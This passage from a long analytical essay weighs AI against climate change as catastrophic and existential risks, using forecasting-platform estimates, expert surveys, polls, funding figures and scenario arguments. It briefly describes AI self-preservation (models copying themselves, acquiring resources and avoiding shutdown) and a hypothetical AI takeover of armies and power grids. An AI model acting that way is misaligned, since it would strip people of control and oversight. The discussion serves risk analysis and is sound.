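Most of the questions are conditional, so one has to multiply the answers. In mid-2026, Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) showed a 35% chance of any such catastrophe. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if one occurred, and Metaculus put the chance that an AI catastrophe would reach near-extinction at 30%. The figures for climate change, which include failed attempts to cool the planet, were 10% on Metaculus and, in late 2024, 1% on Metaculus:

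- AI catastrophe: 35% × 25% = 8.75%
- AI near-extinction: 8.75% × 30% ≈ 2.6%
- Climate catastrophe: 35% × 10% = 3.5%
- Climate near-extinction: 3.5% × 1% = 0.035%

Tamay, who wrote many of the questions, made the same kind of calculation in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* and later updated it. His results appear below with the latest ones.

| | AI: catastrophe | AI: near-extinction | Climate: catastrophe | Climate: near-extinction |
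|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamay's first table | 3.99% | 1.88% | 1.71% | 0.02% |
| September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Latest figures | 8.75% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 0.035% |

AI ranks above climate change on both thresholds in every row. On the latest figures, it almost certainly also ranks higher by the expected share of humanity killed within five years. Even if AI catastrophes short of near-extinction killed only 10% of people, the expected share killed by AI would be about 3.1%. Climate catastrophes would have to kill almost 90% of people on average to match that.

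The figures for a climate catastrophe are much less stable. They fell from 1.71% to less than 0.005%, then rose to 3.5%, partly because the methods differed. Tamay used forecasts that Metaculus had weighted by each person's past accuracy, whereas the latest figures are ordinary medians. If forecasters with good records gave climate change almost no chance of causing a sudden catastrophe, the weighted figure could be close to zero while the median was much higher.

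Metaculus forecasters also disagree widely about climate change's share of the risk. When 261 people had answered, the median was 5% but the mean was 18.5%, so some people must have given very high answers. After only eight more had answered, the median was 10%, with a range of 2% to 38%. Some forecasters may disagree about whether a famine or war that follows a drought is "due to" climate change.

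Different people answer each question, and their answers don't have to be consistent. At one point, forecasters assigned seven causes shares of a future catastrophe that added up to 132%. The shares should therefore be lower on average, though the total doesn't show which ones are too high.

The forecasts for AI have also changed. In late 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would reach near-extinction, more than double the latest figure. The overall chance of near-extinction by AI was about 7.5% then and has since fallen by nearly two-thirds. Forecasters came to think that if AI went wrong, a partial disaster was more likely than they had previously thought.

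The Metaculus forecasts imply a much higher chance of near-extinction than of extinction. *Is it so much to ask* argues that this makes them contradictory, but losing 95% of people is different from losing everyone. Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100* gave a median of 1%, with a range of 0.1% to 8%, which is compatible with a 2.6% chance of near-extinction by AI if many near-extinctions would leave survivors.

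A smaller group of 44 forecasters answered the question most relevant to AI's chance of extinction, Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. Their median was 1% and their mean was 19.1%. In the illustrative example, the order would depend on *F* if the probability were 1%, but AI would rank first whatever the value of *F* if it were 19.1%. Using the median or the mean can therefore affect the order as much as the choice of moral theory.

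### Ord's figures side by side

Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change, which makes AI a hundred times as likely to cause one.

These figures roughly correspond to the chance of non-recovery, so they determine the order only when *F* is large. They do not give an expected death toll for either danger. If all of Ord's AI catastrophes killed everyone, climate change would have to kill more than 10% of humanity in expectation to rank first when *F* is zero. But some of those catastrophes would leave people alive, so the share of humanity AI is expected to kill could be well below 10%.

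### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent estimates of sudden mass death. In May and June, the institute asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. It asked about two paths for AI up to 2030. On the slow path, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while on the rapid path it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

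| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are the experts' medians. The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, and about 30% if progress is slow.

If progress is rapid, AI must rank above climate change on this measure for the typical expert, because all the other causes together account for only a third of the risk. If progress is slow, the order is less clear, because other causes would account for 70% of the risk, but war and pandemics would account for some of that. None of these forecasts measures gradual climate deaths or the chance of extinction.

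People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. Among 59 leaders and researchers at a February 2026 summit on the subject, the median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* pointed out that sceptics are unlikely to attend such a summit. The result fairly summarises what the participants believe, but it is a poor guide to informed opinion in general.

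### The rule with published figures

The rule's result depends as much on climate deaths as on the probability of an AI catastrophe. The table uses two estimates of the share of humanity that climate change is expected to kill: 1% from Bressler and 12.5% from Pearce and Parncutt. For the chance of non-recovery from climate change, it uses 0.01%, 80,000 Hours' rough guess for extinction through indirect effects.

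For the tournament's AI forecasts, the table again uses an assumed death toll of a quarter of humanity for catastrophes with survivors. On the experts' figures, the expected share killed is then (9% × 25%) + 3%, or 5.25%. The last row uses the tournament's fifth-percentile forecast and treats AI as killing either everyone or no one.

| AI forecast | If climate change kills 1% | If climate change kills 12.5% |
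|---|---|---|
| Experts | AI leads at every *F* | AI leads once *F* passes 2.4 |
| Superforecasters | AI leads once *F* passes 0.5 | AI leads once *F* passes 32 |
| One in a million | Climate change leads at every *F* | Climate change leads at every *F* |

Someone who accepts the experts' AI forecast might therefore put climate change first if they also accept Pearce and Parncutt's toll and give little weight to future generations. Someone who accepts Bressler's toll would need a much lower AI estimate to put climate change first. The true toll could easily fall between the two columns, since Bressler's leaves out hunger and war.

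The 0.01% matters less for most of these comparisons. Replacing it with Ord's 0.1% would raise the superforecasters' crossing point in the last column from about 32 to 42. But the change would matter a great deal to anyone whose probability for AI was close to 0.1%.

### What the public believes

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans in a September Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of extinction by AI. Anadolu Agency's *Anket* (Turkish for "survey") reported that a third called the risk moderate, 20% seriously high and 17% almost certain. Almost half wanted developers to pause AI.

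Opinion has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. YouGov measured concern and Politico measured perceived risk, so the sizes of their results aren't directly comparable.

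Neither result ranks AI against climate change, and words like "moderate" could mean very different probabilities. A person might call a 1% risk of extinction high because the outcome is so bad, or call a 20% risk moderate because survival is still more likely.

Asking for numbers doesn't solve the problem. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds. The two versions also gave different examples of rare events. If those answers referred to AI alone, the first would rank AI above climate change at every *F* in the illustrative example, and the second would rank it below.

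Members of the public in the 2026 panel thought smaller AI disasters were less likely than the experts did. They gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the experts' median was 62%. Yet 37% of Politico's respondents called the risk of AI destroying humanity seriously high or almost certain. These were different groups answering different questions, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that poll answers can be read as probabilities.

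Specialists can be inconsistent too. *Is it so much to ask* points out that AI researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI than to the same outcomes caused by AI in any way. The first is part of the second, so it cannot be more likely. The wording of the questions probably affected the answers.

### Whether anyone can check or reward the forecasts

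Nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction, so a forecaster who cares only about points should put the chance at zero. Metaculus users have joked about doing this. The incentive is probably a small problem for questions about 2100, because few current forecasters expect to be alive then.

Avoiding extinction from AI through 2100 would also be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. The tournament's experts gave that outcome a 97% chance and its superforecasters gave it 99.62%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1.

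Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to the subject because feedback takes too long and it is hard to find early events that reliably indicate what will happen decades later. The organisers of the 2022 tournament therefore rewarded other things, including persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of nearer events, and accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast.

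The last method encourages people to think about what a careful group would conclude. Past experiments gave it some support on questions with known answers. But if everyone shares the same mistake, it rewards them for predicting that mistake. The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities for every kind of catastrophe. This is only modest evidence that the lower probabilities were right.

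In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged that researchers do not know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events from people, so the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low. He still thought the forecasts were useful because policy debates already depend on unstated guesses about these risks, and written forecasts show where people disagree.

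### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked about nearer-term events, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
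|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Jacob Steinhardt found similar errors in an experiment on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. The AI experts improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating it.

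Across all the tournament's resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the experts are not necessarily right about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Typical forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended past trends.

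The institute found no significant link between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. People who forecast benchmark scores well were not consistently more or less worried about AI. This makes it hard to use the early results to choose between a 0.38% and a 3% chance of extinction.

The mistakes about AI still matter, because the superforecasters' estimate depended partly on how soon they expected powerful AI. When the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median chance of extinction by AI rose to 1%. A superforecaster who now expects it by then has a reason to raise their estimate at least part of the way to 1%. But 1% is still a third of the experts' estimate, so faster progress alone would not remove the disagreement.

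The institute tested this more directly by bringing together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, so much of their dispute was about how soon the danger would come.

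They also looked for questions that could be settled before 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. Rodriguez and Harris report that even the best such question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap.

If an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. In the illustrative example, if an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the value of *F* needed to rank AI first would then fall from 21 to about 1.

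## What both measures leave out

### Losing the future without mass death

Suppose an AI system gains control of every army and power grid without killing anyone. It feeds people, treats their illnesses and lets them have children, but they never again make an important decision about their own future. Because no one is killed and humanity survives, the event scores zero on both measures.

A human tyranny could score the same on both measures. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, warned that AI surveillance makes a lasting, worldwide autocracy more likely. Governments can already use software to recognise faces and voices and to predict where crimes will happen, and some systems try to read emotions from tiny facial movements. People also behave differently when they believe someone may be watching, so such a regime might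 not need to punish many of them.

Past dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, or another country invaded. A regime with automated weapons would need fewer loyal soldiers, a worldwide one would have no foreign enemies, and an AI ruler would not grow old. Such a regime could still fall, for example if its leaders turned on one another, but these differences are a good reason to think it could outlast any past tyranny.

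Bostrom and Ord intended the term "existential catastrophe" to cover these cases. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain that Ord's phrase "humanity's longterm potential" allows for permanent stagnation or dystopia, as well as extinction and collapse.

Including such outcomes matters a great deal for AI. In the invented example of a hostile takeover, AI had a 12.8% chance of taking control and, on Greenblatt's estimates, a 3.2% chance of causing extinction. In the other 9.6% of cases, some people would live on under its rule. Someone who thinks this would be as bad as extinction should weigh all 12.8% equally. Someone who thinks it would be a tenth as bad gets a much lower figure:

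3.2% + (0.1 × 9.6%) ≈ 4.2%

The two people agree about every probability, but one rates the danger three times as large as the other does. The wider definition would add less to the danger from climate change than to the danger from AI, because warming might cause a permanent collapse or help an authoritarian party win power, but it cannot itself rule people.

### Whether anyone can define humanity's potential

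Kemp's complaint about Ord's climate estimate also applies to AI, because humanity's "potential" depends on what people think humanity should become. Ord would leave them to decide that in a "Long Reflection", a worldwide discussion that might last for centuries. Kemp finds it paradoxical to ask people to protect something now that they can define only afterwards.

Kemp has a second objection to Bostrom's later definition of existential catastrophe, which counts anything that stops humanity from reliably reaching "technological maturity", meaning the highest feasible levels of control over nature and economic productivity. If people decided to stop economic growth and live comfortably within the Earth's limits, he argues, their decision would be an existential catastrophe by that definition, even if it made everyone safer.

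A defender of Ord could reply that people can recognise a loss without knowing exactly what they have lost. When a library burns down, people know that knowledge has been lost even if nobody had read every book. On this reading, humanity's potential is the range of futures still open to it. A tyranny that nobody can remove closes off almost all of them, whereas people who vote to stop economic growth leave their grandchildren free to restart it. This reading also fits the Long Reflection, since people have to be alive and free to take part in it.

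The reply still does not settle every case. An AI might govern so well that people are healthier and happier than ever, and most would vote to keep it even if they could remove it. Whatever definition of potential is used, someone who cares only about happiness may see no catastrophe here, while someone who values self-government may see one of the worst possible outcomes.

Forecasters can partly separate how likely an outcome is from how bad it would be by asking about specific events, such as whether any human institution will still be able to overrule AI systems in 2100. People could then agree on an event's probability while disagreeing openly about how bad it would be. The 2023 survey of AI researchers made this impossible by combining extinction and severe disempowerment in a single probability.

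### Catastrophe by accumulation

Permanent loss may also happen too gradually for anyone to say when it occurred. In *The Precipice*, Ord described an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative one. On the accumulative view, many smaller harms from AI weaken governments, markets and public trust until a shock that society could otherwise have survived causes a permanent collapse.

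Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs.

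These harms also make one another worse. When citizens resist surveillance, governments watch them more closely, which provokes more resistance. People who have lost their jobs and no longer trust the news may be less willing to follow instructions in an emergency. Kasirzadeh compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

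Both measures would miss most of this process. Scoring harms such as fake videos and layoffs separately would put the total danger close to zero, because none of them causes mass death or extinction on its own. A test that counts only mass death within five years similarly misses climate deaths that accumulate slowly.

The story shows that the accumulative view is coherent, but not that such a collapse is likely. Several of the harms have already begun, and societies have often survived high unemployment, propaganda and political violence. The claim that the collapse would be permanent is the least certain part, since many societies have recovered from worse disasters. Still, a person who gives the story only a small probability has a reason to worry about AI even if superintelligence is never built.

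### Risk factors, latent risks and cascades

Accumulation is one way dangers can combine. Ord uses "risk factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, whether or not it could be a catastrophe itself. His standard example is a war between great powers, which might leave most people alive but push governments to build and use more dangerous weapons.

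Kemp and colleagues call a risk latent if it is dormant under some conditions and becomes active under others. Suppose governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. As long as they keep spraying, the world may be better off than it would be with the warming. If a war or a pandemic stops them, the temperature could rise within years by as much as it would otherwise have risen over decades. Because of this "termination shock", cooling the planet could typically turn out better than unchecked warming but have a worse worst case.

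A risk cascade is a chain in which one harm triggers others. For example, a cyclone destroys power lines, and people without air conditioning die in the next heatwave. Failed harvests could start a much larger chain. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four main maize-producing regions, in which the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Whether such losses cause famine would depend on stored food and open trade.

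The Mayan city-state of Caracol shows how much the surrounding conditions can matter. The city came through one drought with few signs of breakdown, but a similar drought at another time coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. Kemp attributes the difference mainly to the warfare and inequality that divided the city by then. An estimate based only on the severity of the drought would have predicted the same result both times.

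AI can be a risk factor too. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe ways in which fairly ordinary systems could make other dangers worse:

- Rivalry over AI could raise tension between nuclear powers and lead developers to cut corners on safety.
- False stories on social media could persuade people to refuse vaccines during a pandemic, or turn voters against climate policy.
- Computing adds to warming. The technology industry produced about 3% to 3.6% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2020.

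They drew these links in a diagram and found that tension between states affected five of the six sources of risk. They concluded, very tentatively, that such tension deserved more attention than state surveillance, which affected only one. But counting links doesn't measure their strength. One strong link to a permanent tyranny could matter more than five weak ones, and they acknowledged that their diagram needed numbers.

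Calling climate change a risk factor in Ord's sense does not by itself show that it deserves priority, because almost anything that makes people poorer or angrier is a risk factor, including bad farm policy. The evidence that warming contributes to conflict mostly concerns countries with weak governments and ethnic divisions. It is less informative about a war between the United States and China, which could threaten the species much more.

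### Kemp's story of the last person

Kemp sets his scenario of combined disasters in 2075, after 4°C of warming. The climate has proved more sensitive than scientists expected, and AI has raised demand for power. After an enormous hurricane hits New York, the United States leads its NATO allies in spraying particles to cool the planet. Other countries object, deepfakes worsen the dispute, and a nuclear war begins.

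The war stops the spraying. A few billion people survive the nuclear winter, but the Earth then warms by 4.5°C within a few decades. Fish stocks have already declined, migrating animals spread new diseases, and a modified smallpox virus has escaped from a laboratory that staff evacuated just before the war. The survivors cannot restart the cooling system, partly because earlier generations used up the easily reached fossil fuels. The last human, a Māori woman, dies near what is now Dunedin, New Zealand.

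Kemp concludes that "No single hazard is an existential risk." He argues that a fairer and more cooperative society might have survived the same environmental conditions. His conclusion rests partly on his definition of risk, which includes how exposed and vulnerable people are and how they respond, as well as the hazard.

Kemp also makes the factual claim that no single hazard is likely to kill everyone directly, and that looking for one leads to science fiction. This is plausible for warming and most natural disasters, but harder to accept for a hostile superintelligence, which could combine several methods of killing people and change its plans when they adapted. Calling AI a single hazard would then hide how many different dangers it could create.

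The story is very unlikely, as any detailed story is. If it needs six steps, and each has a one in five chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is about 1 in 16,000. Kemp presents it only as a speculative example, and many other sequences could end the same way. Their combined probability could be much higher, but nobody knows how to calculate it.

### How much risk would disappear

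Even if several causes have to combine, one can still ask how far the total chance of extinction would fall if one of them disappeared. Suppose there are only three ways for humanity to die out this century:

- Climate change acting alone: 0.01%
- Hostile AI acting alone: 1%
- A war that requires warming, AI and nuclear weapons together: 0.5%

If at most one of these can happen, the total is 1.51%. Removing a cause eliminates every path that needs it.

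| Cause removed | Chance of extinction left | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.00% | 0.51 |
| AI | 0.01% | 1.50 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.01% | 0.50 |

In this example, AI is a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause extinction on its own, but removing AI would reduce the risk of extinction only about three times as much as removing climate change would. Someone who counts only direct extinction would therefore badly underestimate the value of preventing warming, even though AI still ranks first.

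The three falls add up to 2.51 points, well above the total risk of 1.51%, because the war counts in full toward each of its causes. The famine deaths likewise counted in full toward both the drought and the export bans.

The benefit of ending climate change also changes as people remove other causes. If governments had already abolished nuclear weapons, doing so would lower the risk by only 0.01 points. People who disagree about how much climate change matters may therefore be assuming different things about whether the world will solve its other problems first.

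Much of the warming has already happened, so nobody can remove all of climate change. If faster cuts in emissions halved the risk from both paths that involve climate change, the total would fall by about 0.26 points. A government deciding on a policy needs this figure rather than the larger one for removing climate change entirely.

Removing AI would also remove whatever protection it provides. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could help people respond to other dangers, but did not try to estimate the net effect. If AI-designed vaccines prevented pandemics that would otherwise add 0.3 percentage points to the chance of extinction, abolishing AI would lower the total by 1.2 points instead of 1.5. The weakness of the whole method is that the 0.5% for the combined war is a guess.

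### Where the next dollar would help most

A ranking of dangers by size does not tell a donor where to give. Many people who compare causes, especially effective altruists, consider three things. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the problem already receives. A simple version of the calculation is:

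good done by an extra dollar ≈ scale × tractability ÷ current spending

Dividing by current spending matters because an extra million dollars is a large increase for a small field but barely changes the funding of a large one. Early donors also usually fund the best opportunities, leaving less promising ones for later donors.

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* applies this approach to war. It puts the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. But thousands of people in governments and universities already work on the problem, and progress looks very difficult. The article rates expertise in both international conflict and the dangers of advanced AI as more promising, a speciality that is neglected despite the size of the field.

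Climate change receives far more money than AI safety. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026) estimates that the world invested about $2.06 trillion in climate projects in 2025. The best figures for AI safety come from the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a list of grantmakers compiled in mid-2026. Its entries add up to roughly $550 million for 2025, about 1/3,700 of the climate total.

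That comparison is unfair because most climate finance comes from people and companies who expect something else in return. Households spent $332 billion in 2024 on things like electric cars and heat pumps, and banks lent to solar farms to make a profit. The AI figure covers only grants and leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety. It also contains some guesses and double counting.

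Philanthropy is a better comparison. According to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026), foundations and individuals gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion in 2024 to limit climate change.

| | Money | Year |
|---|---|---|
| All climate finance | $2.06 trillion | 2025 |
| Climate philanthropy | $11.7–18.4 billion | 2024 |
| AI safety grants | about $0.55 billion | 2025 |
| AI safety grants (expected) | about $1.8 billion | 2026 |

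If climate philanthropy totaled $15 billion in 2025, donors gave about 27 times as much to climate change as to AI safety. By the simple formula, a donor's next dollar would do more good on climate change only if scale multiplied by tractability were more than about 27 times as high there. If AI safety grants reach $1.8 billion in 2026 and climate giving stays the same, that ratio falls to about eight. The case for AI safety as a neglected cause has therefore weakened quickly, even if the danger has not changed.

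It could also change again, because a few donors provide most of the money. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and the *ai safety funder bulletin* estimates that about $250 million of that will go to AI safety.

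Climate change is much more tractable than AI risk. As Geoffrey Hinton has pointed out, people know how to stop warming. The remedies have also become much cheaper. Between 2010 and 2024, the cost of electricity from new solar panels fell by about 90%, and the cost of battery storage fell by 93%. Burning less fossil fuel also saves lives by reducing air pollution. Kemp cites an estimate that fine particles from fossil fuels caused 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012, about forty times the yearly toll that the World Health Organization projected from climate change. He thinks most cuts in emissions would be worth making even if warming posed no danger.

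AI safety has no comparable remedy that people can buy more of. Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which suggests that another million dollars could pay for research that fails. But the field is young and may still have cheap discoveries to make, and some measures, such as a law that slows development, need political support more than money. Kemp points out that slower development could also reduce surveillance and disinformation.

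Climate change already attracts a great deal of money but still needs more. Abraham and colleagues' lowest estimate is that the world will need $6.2 trillion a year in climate investment by 2035, three times the present amount. They also found that only $64 billion, or about 3% of climate investment, went purely to adaptation in 2024, which includes preparing for heat, floods and failed harvests. The least developed countries received just $36 billion for all climate purposes. A donor who wants to prevent deaths might do much more good there than by helping to finance another solar farm in a rich country.

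The same reasoning applies to time. Gowers, a mathematician, may have more to offer an institute for mathematical work on AI safety than a programme to protect farmland from drought. A hydrologist could reasonably choose the drought programme, even if the two agreed about which danger was greater.

### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction draw limited money and public attention away from problems that already exist. *Big bang, low bar* describes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The usual examples of present harms are biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

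The claim is plausible, but attention to one danger does not have to reduce attention to another. A person who reads that AI could kill everyone might become more interested in AI generally, including its effect on jobs. If other subjects do lose attention, they might be ones unrelated to AI.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated various risks.

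The headlines about AI catastrophe made people more likely to think that AI could cause one, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A later, larger experiment found no such effect, and every group in it thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

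This is good evidence that reading a few headlines does not make people forget about bias or unemployment. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, or about what a parliament would do if it had time to pass only one law. Participants could rate every risk highly, but legislators and donors have to prioritize some risks over others.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the claim that extinction warnings distract from AI's current problems largely unsupported, partly because politicians such as Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had acted on current problems while scrutinising proposals about future ones. President Biden's executive order on AI, which followed the wave of extinction warnings in 2023, addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. However, nobody knows whether the order would have done more about these problems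 without the warnings.

Extinction does not seem to have dominated the news either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that reporters concentrated on tangible harms, such as misuse, misinformation and damage to the economy and environment. The break-outs and resignations of 2026 came later and may have changed the coverage.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction is a poor way to get people's attention. They report that it has not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. If the researchers are right, campaigners against extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

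None of this research tested whether fear of AI draws support away from climate change, but figures on giving allow a rough check. Climate philanthropy reached a record in 2024, after the first wave of AI extinction warnings, and exceeded 2% of the world's charitable giving for the first time (Menon and Dooley, 2026, *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*). It might have grown faster without competition from AI safety. But if every dollar given to AI safety in 2025 had gone to climate change instead, climate giving would have been only about 3% to 5% higher. Based on the grants expected for 2026, the most climate giving could lose that year is 10% to 15%.
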